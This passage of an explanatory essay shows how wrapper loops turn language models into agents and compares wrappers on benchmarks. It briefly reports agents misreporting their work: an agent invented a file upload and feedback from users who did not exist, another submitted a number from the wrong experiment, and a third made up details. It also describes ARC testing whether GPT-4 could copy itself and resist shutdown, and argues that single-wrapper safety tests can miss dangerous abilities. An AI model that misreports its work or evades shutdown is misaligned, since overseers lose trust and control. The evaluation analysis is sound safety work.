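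Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, agreed with Barak that predictors are much safer than systems with goals, and with Gwern that people would make agents out of them anyway. He was still fairly optimistic, because an agent built around a language model takes its goal and does much of its reasoning in ordinary language, so people can read what it is planning. He thought this made such an agent easier to align with the goals people intend than any other realistic kind of first AGI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy similarly suggested that aligning such an agent with its user's intent might be about as hard as "stating that intent in plain English".

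This is partly right. Older arguments about AI risk described a machine that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room to make sure the cauldron is full, and language models don't usually misunderstand requests in that way. But Auto-GPT worked in plain English and still got the privacy policy wrong, and its readable reasoning included feedback from users who did not exist.

Being easy to align with its operator also doesn't make an agent safe if the operator wants something terrible. Mowshowitz mentions ChaosGPT, an agent whose operator told it to cause mayhem and destroy the human race. The goal was easy to understand, and the agent did no damage only because agents of that kind were not yet capable.

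## How many steps separate a predictor from an agent

Karnofsky's tool and his agent differed by a single line of instructions, but getting from a base language model to something like OpenClaw takes about eleven steps. The model developer takes the first two in training, the wrapper's code adds the next five, and the last four depend on how somebody sets up and runs the agent.

| Stage | Step | What it makes possible |
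|---|---|---|
| Training | Train the model to follow instructions | The model answers a request instead of continuing it |
| Training | Train the model on tool calls | The model reliably writes actions in a fixed format |
| Code | Describe the available actions in the prompt | The model can pick an action that exists |
| Code | Parse the reply | The wrapper can separate the action from the text around it |
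| Code | Execute the action | The model's text has an effect |
| Code | Append the result | The next reply can take account of what happened |
| Code | Repeat until a stop condition | The agent can do tasks that need many actions |
| Running | Keep a lasting memory | The agent can pick up earlier work in a new session |
| Running | Set a timer | The agent can start without a message from a person |
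| Running | Supply accounts and credentials | The agent can use other services in the operator's name |
| Running | Remove the approval prompt | The agent can act while nobody is watching |

Many agents skip some of these, and only one step, executing the action, turns text into something that happens.

### Training a model to keep to a format

An agent can work without either training step. ReAct used a base model, Google's PaLM, and prompted it with a few completed examples that alternated between reasoning and actions. The main difficulty is getting a base model to stick to the format.

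Suppose the prompt contains an instruction to put one command between two markers in every reply, followed by a task. A base model might continue with a second task, a discussion of the rules or the log of a whole session. In a log, a command's output comes right after the command, so a base model that writes a correct command may well go on to make up the output too. A wrapper author can prevent some of this by stopping the model as soon as it writes the marker for a result. But any stray text that gets through becomes part of the document that the model continues next, so later replies are likely to drift further from the format.

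Even occasional errors matter in a long task. If each reply has a 95% chance of being in the right format, and the errors are independent, the chance of twenty correctly formatted replies in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99.9% per reply, the chance is about 98%.

Instruction training teaches the model to treat the rules as something to obey, which reduces formatting errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, a tutorial for programmers by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, warns that weaker models in particular sometimes format an action wrongly. When this happens, the tutorial's wrapper sends the model a reminder with an example of the correct format.

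A developer can go further by training the model on many tasks in which a good reply contains a tool call in a set format and the next piece of text is the result of that call. *How to Write an Agent* (2025) gives a typical call, a few lines of structured text containing the function name "get_current_weather" and the location "San Francisco". The wrapper looks up the weather, returns the answer to the model and repeats the cycle.

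Some developers train their models on particular tools. According to mathspp's *Write a coding agent from first principles better tools*, Anthropic trained its models on the exact definitions of two tools, one for running commands and one for editing text, though both run on the user's side.

As a result, wrapper authors have less to explain. The instructions and tool definitions for Pi, the small coding agent at the core of OpenClaw, total fewer than 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Pi's author, Mario Zechner, writes in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025) that the leading models have had so much of this kind of training that they "inherently understand what a coding agent is", and he saw no need for 10,000 tokens of instructions.

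Beyond the format, developers increasingly train planning, checking and error recovery into the model itself, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026). In 2023, Auto-GPT had to prompt the model for a plan and a criticism at every step.

A possible counterexample is mini-SWE-agent, a stripped-down coding agent from researchers at Princeton and Stanford. It ignores the models' built-in format for tool calls and looks for a command in the ordinary text of the reply. The project page, *Mini SWE Agent*, says it therefore works with "literally any model". This shows that a wrapper doesn't need the built-in format, but it's weak evidence that models don't need training on tools, because the models the page mentions using, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had already had plenty of it.

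### The loop

The five code steps fit in about ten lines. In this sketch, `model` sends text to a language model and returns its reply:

```
history = [rules, available actions, task]
for turn in 1 to 20:
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    if reply starts with "DONE":
        stop
    action = find_action(reply)
    if there is no action:
        result = "Please give one command in the required format."
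    else:
        result = run(action)
    add result to history
```

The list of actions can be very short. Many wrappers offer little more than the shell, the program that runs commands people type into a computer. A shell command can read and write files, install software or fetch a web page, so one tool covers most of what an agent might do on a computer.

Suppose the operator wants to know how many words there are in a soup recipe, and remembers the file as soup.txt.

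1. The model's first reply contains the command `wc -w soup.txt`, which counts the words in that file. The wrapper runs it and gets an error because no file has that name. It adds the error to the history.
2. The model now receives the rules, the task, its own first reply and the error. Its second reply contains `wc -w *soup*`, which counts the words in any file with "soup" in its name. The wrapper runs this and adds the output, "212 leek-soup.txt".
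3. The third reply is "DONE: the recipe is in leek-soup.txt and has 212 words." The wrapper finds the word DONE and stops.

The model never had direct access to the disk. It recovered from the wrong file name only because the wrapper had added the error to the text.

A person can do the wrapper's part by hand. In *Build an agent from scratch*, a DeepLearning.AI lesson, the model has to find the combined weight of a Border Collie and a Scottish Terrier. The instructor first runs each action the model outputs and passes back the result. Two actions look up the breeds' weights, and a third adds 37 and 20 to get 57 pounds. The instructor then writes a search pattern to find the action in each reply and puts the process in a loop. The loop adds no new kind of action, but it removes the need for a person to pass messages, which matters a good deal if there are hundreds of them.

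Programmers have published several complete versions of this loop. Lieret and colleagues wrote one in about 60 lines, and O'Reilly published *How to Build a General-Purpose AI Agent in 131 Lines of Python*. These counts exclude the model and the libraries that the programs call, but they are a fair measure of how much code a wrapper author has to write.

The stop condition varies more than the other parts of the loop. The sketch above stops at a key word or after twenty turns. Pi's loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. Zechner set no limit on the number of turns because he had "never found a use case for that".

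### What a run costs

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so a simple wrapper sends the entire history every time. Suppose the starting prompt is P tokens long and each turn adds d tokens of replies and results. On the first turn the model reads P tokens, on the second P + d, and on turn k it reads P + (k − 1)d. Over n turns the total is

nP + dn(n − 1)/2.

With P = 2,000, d = 1,000 and n = 20, the prompt accounts for 40,000 tokens and the accumulated history for 190,000, for a total of 230,000. The text sent on the last turn is only 21,000 tokens, and the rest comes from rereading the same material. Because of the n² in the formula, doubling the number of turns to 40 nearly quadruples the total, to 860,000 tokens.

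The length of the starting prompt matters too, because the model rereads it on every turn. Zechner found that one popular add-on for controlling a web browser uses 13,700 tokens to describe its 21 tools. Over twenty turns, those descriptions add up to 274,000 tokens, more than the whole run in the example, even if the agent never opens the browser.

The formula fits mini-SWE-agent well, because every step adds to its history. It overstates the bill for many other agents, because developers often charge less for text that the model has read recently, and wrappers such as OpenClaw shorten the history when it gets too long. Willison's *19 posts tagged "agent-definitions"* quotes Anthropic's report that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and groups of agents about fifteen times as many. The loop is easy to write but can be expensive to run for a long time, so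 Etzioni's 2023 warning about accidental bills was sensible.

### Memory, timers, accounts and approval

On its own, the loop starts only when somebody gives it a task, and it keeps no memory after it stops. The running steps remove both limits without changing the model.

Memory usually means saving text and putting it back into a later prompt. Pi, for example, has no built-in to-do list or planning mode, and Zechner suggests having the agent keep its tasks in TODO.md and its plan in PLAN.md, files it can read again in another session. BabyAGI used a more elaborate method, a vector database. Belcic and Stryker explain in *What is BabyAGI?* that the database stores each result as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the program can find earlier results related to the current task.

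A timer is code that sends the model a message when no person has. OpenClaw calls its timer a heartbeat. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives the default interval as 30 minutes, or an hour with certain Anthropic logins. Each heartbeat is an ordinary turn in the agent's main session, and the operator can add a checklist. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) describes an early version in which the default message told the agent to consider outstanding tasks and to "Checkup sometimes on your human during (user local) day time".

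That sentence probably explains some of the impression that OpenClaw agents had a will of their own. When an agent asks its operator at three in the afternoon how the day is going, it is responding to a message from the wrapper. These messages still affect what the agent does, since at the default interval they give it 48 chances a day to start something. If the session already contains 50,000 tokens, the heartbeats could use 2.4 million input tokens a day before the agent does any work.

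Accounts and credentials determine where an agent can act. Auto-GPT couldn't upload its website, partly because it had no login for a server. An agent usually needs an API key or subscription to reach the model (unless the model runs locally) and logins for the services it uses on the operator's behalf.

The bare loop has no approval prompt, so removing one is a step only in wrappers that add it. The sketch above runs whatever command it finds. An author who wants a person to approve each action has to add code for that, as a tutorial from NVIDIA does by printing every command and waiting for the user to type "y". Coding agents such as Claude Code also request approval for almost every command by default, but each has a setting that turns the prompts off, which Willison calls "YOLO mode". Pi has no approval prompts and no setting to turn them on, so a user who wants them would have to add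 them.

### Four wrappers compared

| Wrapper | What the model does each turn | What the wrapper can do | When it stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BabyAGI | Answers the first task on a list, then in separate calls adds new tasks and reorders the list | Stores the answers | When the operator stops it | 140 lines, of which 105 are code |
| Original Auto-GPT | Writes a thought, reasoning, a plan, a criticism and one command | Searches the web, writes files, starts other agents | When the model gives a finishing command or the operator stops approving steps | 7,300 lines after about two weeks |
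| mini-SWE-agent | Writes one shell command | Runs any shell command | When the model gives a finishing command | About 100 lines for the agent itself |
| OpenClaw's original core, Pi | Makes one or more tool calls | Reads, writes and edits files, runs any shell command | When a reply contains no tool call | No published count |

BabyAGI has memory and repetition but lacks the most important step, executing actions. Nakajima's notes in *BabyAGI* describe it as a 105-line, cut-down version of an agent he had shared on Twitter. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a guide to LangChain's own version, explains that without tools it makes a list of tasks but gets no concrete results. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* describes an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

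LangChain added the missing step without redesigning BabyAGI. It kept BabyAGI's three kinds of model call and gave the one that carries out tasks some tools to use. LangChain's version also stops when the task list is empty or after a maximum number of rounds.

Auto-GPT had nearly all of the code steps and most of the running steps from the beginning. Its prompt listed the commands and specified JSON, a standard data format, for every reply, with one part for the model's thoughts and another for a command and its inputs. The program looked up the command by name and ran the matching function. Much of the program's extra length came from separate functions for each kind of action, such as searching, browsing and saving a file.

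mini-SWE-agent, by contrast, is a small wrapper. Its developers had written a larger agent in 2024 with special tools and interfaces, but a year later they decided that better models had made most of that unnecessary. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) counts about 100 lines in the core loop, excluding the code that contacts the model, runs the commands and starts the program. The agent's only tool is the shell. Each reply must contain exactly one command, or the model gets an error message explaining the format.

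OpenClaw is large, but it grew around a loop that is nearly as simple. In *Pi* (2026), Ronacher, a programmer who knows both authors, describes Pi as what is "under the hood" and OpenClaw as the result of connecting Pi to a chat service. OpenClaw's *Agent Loop (Clawdis)* (2026), documentation from the same month, shows the program handing each message directly to Pi's core. Pi has since grown from four built-in tools to eight, according to Real Python's *Pi*, but only the original four are on by default.

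The current description, OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, divides a run into six steps. OpenClaw receives a message, puts the prompt together, calls the model, runs the tools, streams the reply and saves a record. Most of the document is about what happens when something goes wrong. For example, a model sometimes prints a tool call as ordinary text instead of using the proper format. OpenClaw doesn't execute the printed call. It can ask the model once to correct it, and if the model makes the same mistake, OpenClaw reports a failure. Other rules keep two runs from writing to the same record at once and prevent a retry from repeating an action that may already have happened.

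A program that thousands of people rely on needs all of that, even if a weekend project doesn't. *Build an autonomous agent using this simple recipe*, another DeepLearning.AI piece, recommends trying the bare loop but warns that hardly any commercially valuable agents of the time used it, because reliable ones needed much more code to guide them. The short line counts therefore show how much code it takes to build a working agent, and a dependable one takes more.

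### The loop in OpenAI's tests of GPT-4

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, put GPT-4 in a loop before hobbyists did. OpenAI gave ARC early versions of the model before releasing it, and ARC wanted to find out whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. According to a footnote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC combined GPT-4 with "a simple read-execute-print loop" that let the model run code, reason in writing and pass work to copies of itself.

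ARC then looked at whether this program, running on a rented server with a small amount of money and an account for a language model API, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down. The evaluators had therefore taken the code steps and supplied credentials. They found the early versions of the model ineffective at these tasks, but they had not trained it for the tasks and did not have the version that OpenAI released.

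Another tester gave GPT-4 chemistry tools, including searches of the literature and of a supplier's catalogue. The prompt described the tools and a ReAct-style format, gave no worked example, and asked for a compound similar to a leukaemia drug. In the published extract, GPT-4 sends a compound's name to one tool, which rejects the name because it accepts only a molecule's structure written as a line of code. In its next reply, GPT-4 looks up that code, the same kind of recovery as in the soup example.

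OpenAI published these tests in March 2023, the same month Richards uploaded Auto-GPT. The company therefore knew that a short loop could turn its model into an agent, and anyone who read the footnote could have known it too. The hobbyists added a version that other people could download.

### Why the count varies

Eleven is a reasonable count, but several others are also reasonable and could describe the same program. Guo and colleagues split the wrapper into six parts: what the agent observes, how the wrapper assembles the prompt, the control loop, the available actions, the stored state, and checks on the results. They also list a survey that divides it into seven layers. freeCodeCamp's *How to build and secure a personal AI agent with OpenClaw* follows a message through seven stages, while OpenClaw's own documentation has six. Hannah Moran of Anthropic defined agents in a workshop as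 "models using tools in a loop", which makes the wrapper sound like a single thing.

The starting point matters more. Someone who starts with a base model has all eleven steps left, while someone who starts with an instruction-following model trained to use tools has nine. Steinberger started with Claude Code and had even fewer.

The number of steps is also a poor measure of the effort involved. Training a leading model takes a company with a great deal of computing power, while the wrapper in the NVIDIA tutorial takes an hour to write. The tutorial uses an open-weights model, which a person can run at home with about 20 gigabytes of disk space and a powerful graphics card. If the argument about predictors depends on the remaining step being hard, it was already weak in 2023, and the step has become easier since, as developers have moved more of the work into training.

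Some model developers now run the loop as well. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released an API for agents that can search the web and run code on Mistral's own servers. Willison described it as "a system prompt plus a bundle of tools running in a loop". The product is an agent, although the model inside it is still a predictor. A programmer who uses it to search the web or run code sends a request and gets back the result of several actions without writing a loop.

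People can also install a ready-made wrapper instead of writing one. According to freeCodeCamp, OpenClaw requires a recent version of Node.js (the software that runs it), an Anthropic API key, WhatsApp on a phone, a machine that stays on, and enough confidence to edit a few settings files. The user then links the agent to WhatsApp much as they would link a second computer. Version 2.0 has since simplified the setup.

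That user mostly has to supply accounts and a goal. The wrapper handles some of the other steps by default. For example, OpenClaw's heartbeat is on unless the operator turns it off, so a person can run an agent that wakes itself every half hour without having chosen that.

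## How much ability a wrapper adds

Adding a wrapper takes little work, and it lets a model do many things it can't do alone. It is less clear whether a sophisticated wrapper does much better than a simple one, because experimental results conflict.

### A wrapper compared with none

Some tasks are impossible without tools. Even a very capable model can't count the words in a recipe it has never seen. Most questions in GAIA, a 466-question test for general assistants, also need tools, because answering them takes web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Without a wrapper, a model could answer only the questions whose answers it could remember or work out unaided. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, running in a plain ReAct loop, got 56% of the questions right at Level 2, the middle of three levels. Most of that score probably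 depends on having a wrapper, but it also depends on the model, and there is no sensible way to split the credit.

A wrapper can make a model perform worse when the prompt already contains everything the model needs. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) removed short pieces of code from Django, a Python framework for building websites, and had models write them again. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weights model, got 64% right when asked directly but 9% inside SWE-agent, the larger predecessor of mini-SWE-agent. A smaller version of the model fell from 53% to zero.

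This comparison slightly disadvantages the wrapper, because the bare model received the whole source file with the question, while the agent received only the file's location and had ten steps to open it, write the code and submit an answer. Shibaev and colleagues also tested a version of the larger model that other researchers had trained on records of SWE-agent runs. It scored 67% with no wrapper, 40% with ten steps and 64% with 75 steps. So the wrapper gave the model extra work but no extra information, and with enough steps the model scored about as well as it had without the wrapper.

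### A better wrapper compared with an ordinary one

Starace's experiment was mainly about the choice of wrapper. It put five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI through 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each, in three wrappers:

- **ReAct:** the plain loop, with no separate planning stage.
- **Planner-actor-rater:** the model plays three roles, which are planning the work, doing it and reviewing progress.
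- **Planner-executor:** the model writes a plan without using any tools, and then a fresh prompt carries the plan out with tools.

The largest gap between wrappers was 28 points, for Opus 4.7 on Level 2, where it scored 84% with planner-actor-rater and 56% with ReAct. At the same level, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored only 6 points higher with its best wrapper than with its worst.

There are several reasons to be careful with the 28 points. The ReAct wrapper had a different web tool from the other two and no text editor, so the gap reflects the tools as well as the loop. The two planning wrappers had identical tools, and Starace's statistical model gives them nearly the same advantage over ReAct for Opus. In other words, Opus's big gap appears exactly where the tools changed. (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did score 11 points higher in planner-executor than in planner-actor-rater, with the same tools.)

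Starace also completed only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs, mostly because of a fault in how Anthropic's service returned web pages. The 28-point gap excludes the runs with this fault, and counting them as failures halves it to 14 points. To save money, Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off. In that mode a model reasons at length before it answers, so the planning wrappers may have added reasoning that the models would normally do themselves.

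METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in February 2026. It normally tests models in its own two wrappers, ReAct and Triframe. Triframe has the model suggest several possible actions, rate them and carry out the best one. Some people suspected that METR was underrating models by not using the developers' own coding agents, so it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It then compared each model's time horizon with the one it had in METR's wrappers. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that an agent completes about half the time.

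METR then resampled the results many times to see how often each wrapper came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, nearly an even split. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything Codex was worse. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The transcripts suggest why the products did no better. People mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes along, but METR's tests had no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway.

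To check whether Claude Code needed more tokens, METR quadrupled its budget, but the result barely changed. METR also acknowledges that its adaptations of Claude Code and Codex were rough, and that a version of GPT-5 trained specially for Codex might have done better. The comparison was tougher on the products than it looks, because each was compared with the plain wrapper that seemed to suit its model better in METR's preliminary tests (ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5).

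The most direct comparison of wrappers that anyone can download is Vats and Golev's 2026 machine learning conference paper, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source wrappers on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between wrappers. Only the largest gap, equal to four of the 50 tasks, was distinguishable from chance.

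But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. Each wrapper had its own typical way of failing, whichever model was inside it. Agents tended to fail in Goose through bad reasoning, in OpenHands by running out of turns or making mistakes when checking their work, and in OpenCode by sitting idle until time ran out.

### When the best wrapper depends on the model

In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data behind a published scientific paper and has to reproduce a result. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 39 of these tasks, running each model in its developer's own wrapper and in two open-source ones.

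| Model | Developer's own wrapper | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% to 97.4% | 84.6% | 51.3% |

CORE-Agent was the best wrapper for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4, which scored about 44 points higher in Codex at the same reasoning setting. Reasoning settings varied elsewhere in the table. For example, Opus 4.6 had reasoning on in Claude Code and off in CORE-Agent, which makes its perfect score in CORE-Agent more surprising.

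Many of the failures in CORE-Agent came from reading charts. GPT-5.4 got its answer by looking at an image in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% of its Codex runs. This worked well when the paper's code had run properly, but when the agent fell back on an image after giving up on the code, it was right only about half the time.

In one task, CORE-Agent's links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6, with the same wrapper and problem, deleted the links, made new ones and got the right answer. GPT-5.4's failure is hard to attribute to either the model or the wrapper, since a better wrapper would have avoided the problem and a better model solved it.

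Zeng, Huang and He (2026) found in *LOCA-bench* that one of Anthropic's own tools raised Opus 4.5's score and another lowered it. The benchmark's tasks are office chores, such as collecting exam dates from emails and a course website, and the amount of material the agent must search can be increased. With 128,000 tokens of material, Opus 4.5 succeeded 34.0% of the time in a plain ReAct loop and 26.7% of the time in Claude Agent, Anthropic's ready-made wrapper. In Claude Agent, it launched helper agents without the tools they needed, filled much of its context window with their useless replies, and eventually made up some of the details.

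Adding programmatic tool calling, a different Anthropic feature, to the plain loop raised the score to 49.3%. It lets the model write a short program that uses the tools and returns only the final result. This helps because a program can go through every page of a shop's catalogue without filling the prompt with products. Without the feature, one agent looked at the first 100 products, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200.

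The gap was even bigger on ARC-AGI-3, a test run by ARC Prize in which the player has to discover the rules of small games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard wrapper, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9%. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), ARC Prize recorded the higher score with a "Provider Adapter", a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The standard run already used the maximum reasoning effort, so extra reasoning can't explain the 37-point difference.

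Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports. That run also used an adapted set-up. The model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter, so the adapter accounts for at most the last 37 points. The standard score also rose by about 8 points in two months when the model changed. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore goes too far in the conclusion its title states.

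### Explaining the disagreement

Chance explains some of the smaller differences, because 39 or 50 tasks are too few to distinguish two wrappers that are 5 points apart. But it can't explain the gap between GPT-5.4's CORE-Bench results in CORE-Agent and in Codex. Allowing for the small sample, the model's true success rate is probably between 36% and 66% in CORE-Agent and between 83% and 99% in Codex.

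Starace predicted before running the experiment that only weak models would need a good wrapper, but among Anthropic's models this held only on the easier questions. There, the gap between the best and worst wrappers was 25 points for the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for the strongest, Opus 4.7. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so the choice of wrapper affected Opus 4.7 the most. These figures exclude the faulty runs. A better model may need less help with a given task, but people then give it harder tasks.

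The kind of task also seems to matter. METR's tasks and those of Vats and Golev are mostly software work, and a shell is enough for most of that, so wrappers that provide one have less room to differ. The LOCA-bench tasks are hard because there is too much to read, and a wrapper can help with that. Memory might also explain the ARC-AGI-3 gap, since the standard wrapper relies on the model's own notes, but that is a guess. Task type doesn't fully explain the gaps either, because CORE-Bench is also software work and has one of the largest.

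The remaining factor is the fit between a particular model and a particular wrapper, and the best evidence for it comes from Shibaev and colleagues. Without a wrapper, the ordinary Qwen model scored 64% and the one trained on SWE-agent's records scored 67%. Inside SWE-agent, with ten steps, they scored 9% and 40%. The training had taught the second model to work in that wrapper without making it much better at writing the code. In their survey, Guo and colleagues likewise treat an agent's performance as a property of the model and wrapper together.

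Models should do best in their own developers' wrappers if fit matters, but this advantage is unreliable. *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a "home-field advantage", for example for Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's wrapper. But the same model did worse in Anthropic's wrapper on LOCA-bench and no better in METR's tests.

Many of the large gaps come from one wrapper doing unusually badly with one model, rather than from one doing unusually well. GPT-5.4 scored 97% and 85% in two wrappers at the same setting, but only 51% in CORE-Agent. This suggests that, at least for software work, a wrapper author gets most of the available ability by avoiding serious mistakes, and clever design adds less. With ARC-AGI-3 and programmatic tool calling, however, a reasonable basic wrapper still left a lot of ability unused.

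### The same wrapper with different models

Changing the model usually makes more difference than changing the wrapper. In Starace's planner-executor wrapper, Haiku 4.5 answered 22.6% of the Level 1 questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 84.9%. Li and colleagues ran nine models in a single wrapper on 138 long tasks, and scores ranged from 27.0% for an open-weights Qwen model to 56.5% for GPT-5.2.

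Nadgir and colleagues kept Codex fixed across successive versions of GPT-5. The original GPT-5 solved 33 of the 39 tasks, GPT-5.1 solved 34, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each solved 37. Scores generally rose with newer versions, as expected, but the original was already so close to a perfect score that it left little room to improve, and the differences could be due to chance.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) compared how much the model and the wrapper contribute to an agent's success. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on simulated scientific work in eight fields, including identifying the metals in a solution and working out a hidden electrical circuit. They used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weights GPT-OSS-120B) and two wrappers, and tested the models' knowledge and reasoning with separate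 quizzes. They then used a statistical model to find which factors predicted success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model could explain, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the wrapper for 1.5%.

The 1.5% figure is weak evidence that wrappers matter little, because the experiment compared only two simple, similar wrappers. One was ReAct, and the other was a loop that used the models' built-in format for tool calls. Comparing two similar models would likewise make the choice of model seem unimportant. Variance is also measured in squared units, which makes a small factor look even smaller. A ratio of 28 to 1 in variance is only about 5 to 1 in the size of the typical effect.

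Another experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues is more convincing because it gave agents much more help. Before they started, the agents received the opening steps of an earlier successful run. On routine jobs, such as training a model to predict a material's properties, one or two good steps raised the success rate. On problems that required forming and testing hypotheses, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. A wrapper can give a model evidence but can't easily make the model use it. In 68% of all the runs the researchers analysed, an agent gathered a piece of evidence and then ignored it.

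### Compounding errors and the agents of 2023

The agents of 2023 failed more because of their models than because of their wrappers. Auto-GPT's constant plans and criticisms gave it more structure than Pi has today, but its model couldn't get a long series of steps right.

The earlier calculation about formatting errors applies to any kind of mistake. An agent that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ, if the steps are independent and it cannot repair mistakes. An agent that is 90% reliable at each step therefore has about a 12% chance of completing 20 steps (0.9²⁰), while one that is 99% reliable has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰). The agent has an even chance of completing a task that takes ln 0.5 / ln p steps.

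| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps with an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | 6 or 7 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent handle tasks about ten times as long. In a loop, a model that is right 90% of the time at each step will fail at most 20-step jobs, while one that is right 99% of the time will usually succeed. Somebody who only asks single questions may not notice much difference between the two. Lower error rates may be why the same basic loop went from a curiosity in 2023 to a useful tool two years later.

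The 90% figure is an illustration, not a measurement of GPT-4, and neither assumption is quite true. Agents do repair mistakes, as in the soup example. If an agent notices and fixes a fraction r of its errors, its reliability per step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. An agent that gets 90% of steps right and fixes half of its errors has an effective reliability of 95% per step, which raises its chance of completing 20 steps from 12% to 36%.

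Wrappers may help agents recover from errors. On Starace's Level 2 questions, agents that hit a tool error still reached the right answer 38% of the time in ReAct, 57% in planner-actor-rater and 51% in planner-executor. Differences in tools confound this comparison too. Newer models also recover well in a plain loop. In a trial by Nadgir and colleagues, GPT-5.4 in Codex at least partly overcame all but 2 of the 114 obstacles it met while reproducing published results. That count comes from runs in which the agent needed no help, so it somewhat overstates how well the agent recovers.

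Errors aren't independent either, and in 2023 this probably made things worse. A mistake stays in the text the model reads next, so it can cause others. Auto-GPT's imaginary file upload carried over into its next step this way. An agent can't repair a mistake like that unless it notices it, and in this case no error message appeared.

### What a test with one wrapper can miss

AI developers and outside testers check whether a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer systems, partly to decide what safeguards it needs. If they test it in only one wrapper, they learn what it can do in that wrapper, but later users may find one that lets it do more.

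Suppose a developer's rule is that a model needs extra safeguards once it can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks. If GPT-5.4 scored the same on those tasks as on CORE-Bench, it would be below the threshold in CORE-Agent, at 51%, and above it in Codex, at 95%. A tester who used only CORE-Agent could run the test correctly and still miss that the model needs the safeguards. A high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the wrapper was a poor fit.

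Testers know about this problem. According to Starace, METR treats the figures in its main paper on time horizons as reasonable lower bounds, and it spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning wrappers for two of the models and less on the others. Starace also cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems when little effort went into drawing out its abilities and 62.2% when a lot did.

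Someone who wants to misuse a model can also try several wrappers, so the best single wrapper's score may understate the risk. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang et al., 2026) looked at five open-source wrappers that had all run GPT-4o on the same 300 software problems. The best wrapper solved 147, but 184 were solved by at least one of the five, and only 52 were solved by all five.

Some of those 37 are probably due to luck. If a model has an even chance of solving a problem, one attempt succeeds half the time, but at least one of five attempts succeeds 97% of the time. On sixty such problems, five identical wrappers would together solve about 58, while a single run would typically solve about 30. Hao and colleagues did not run one wrapper five times to check. Whether the gain comes from luck may not matter much for misuse, since an attacker can also try again if there is some way to tell which attempt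 worked.

Two other findings that Starace cites are more reassuring. Ndzomga compared 33 wrappers in 2026 and found that changing the wrapper shifted models' scores but left their ranking fairly stable, so a test with one wrapper can still show which of two models is more capable. Gringras tested six models in four set-ups the same year and found that the wrapper had little effect on measures of how safely a model behaves when the question format stayed the same. The main worry is therefore tests that measure whether a model's ability is above or below a fixed line.

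Starace suggests running at least one alternative wrapper to see whether the score changes, which takes little extra work. For a safety test, a plain loop and the developer's own wrapper would be a sensible minimum. Running both would have revealed GPT-5.4's problem with CORE-Agent, but it wouldn't reveal the effect of a wrapper improvement invented after the model's release.

### Amateur wrappers and the laboratories' own

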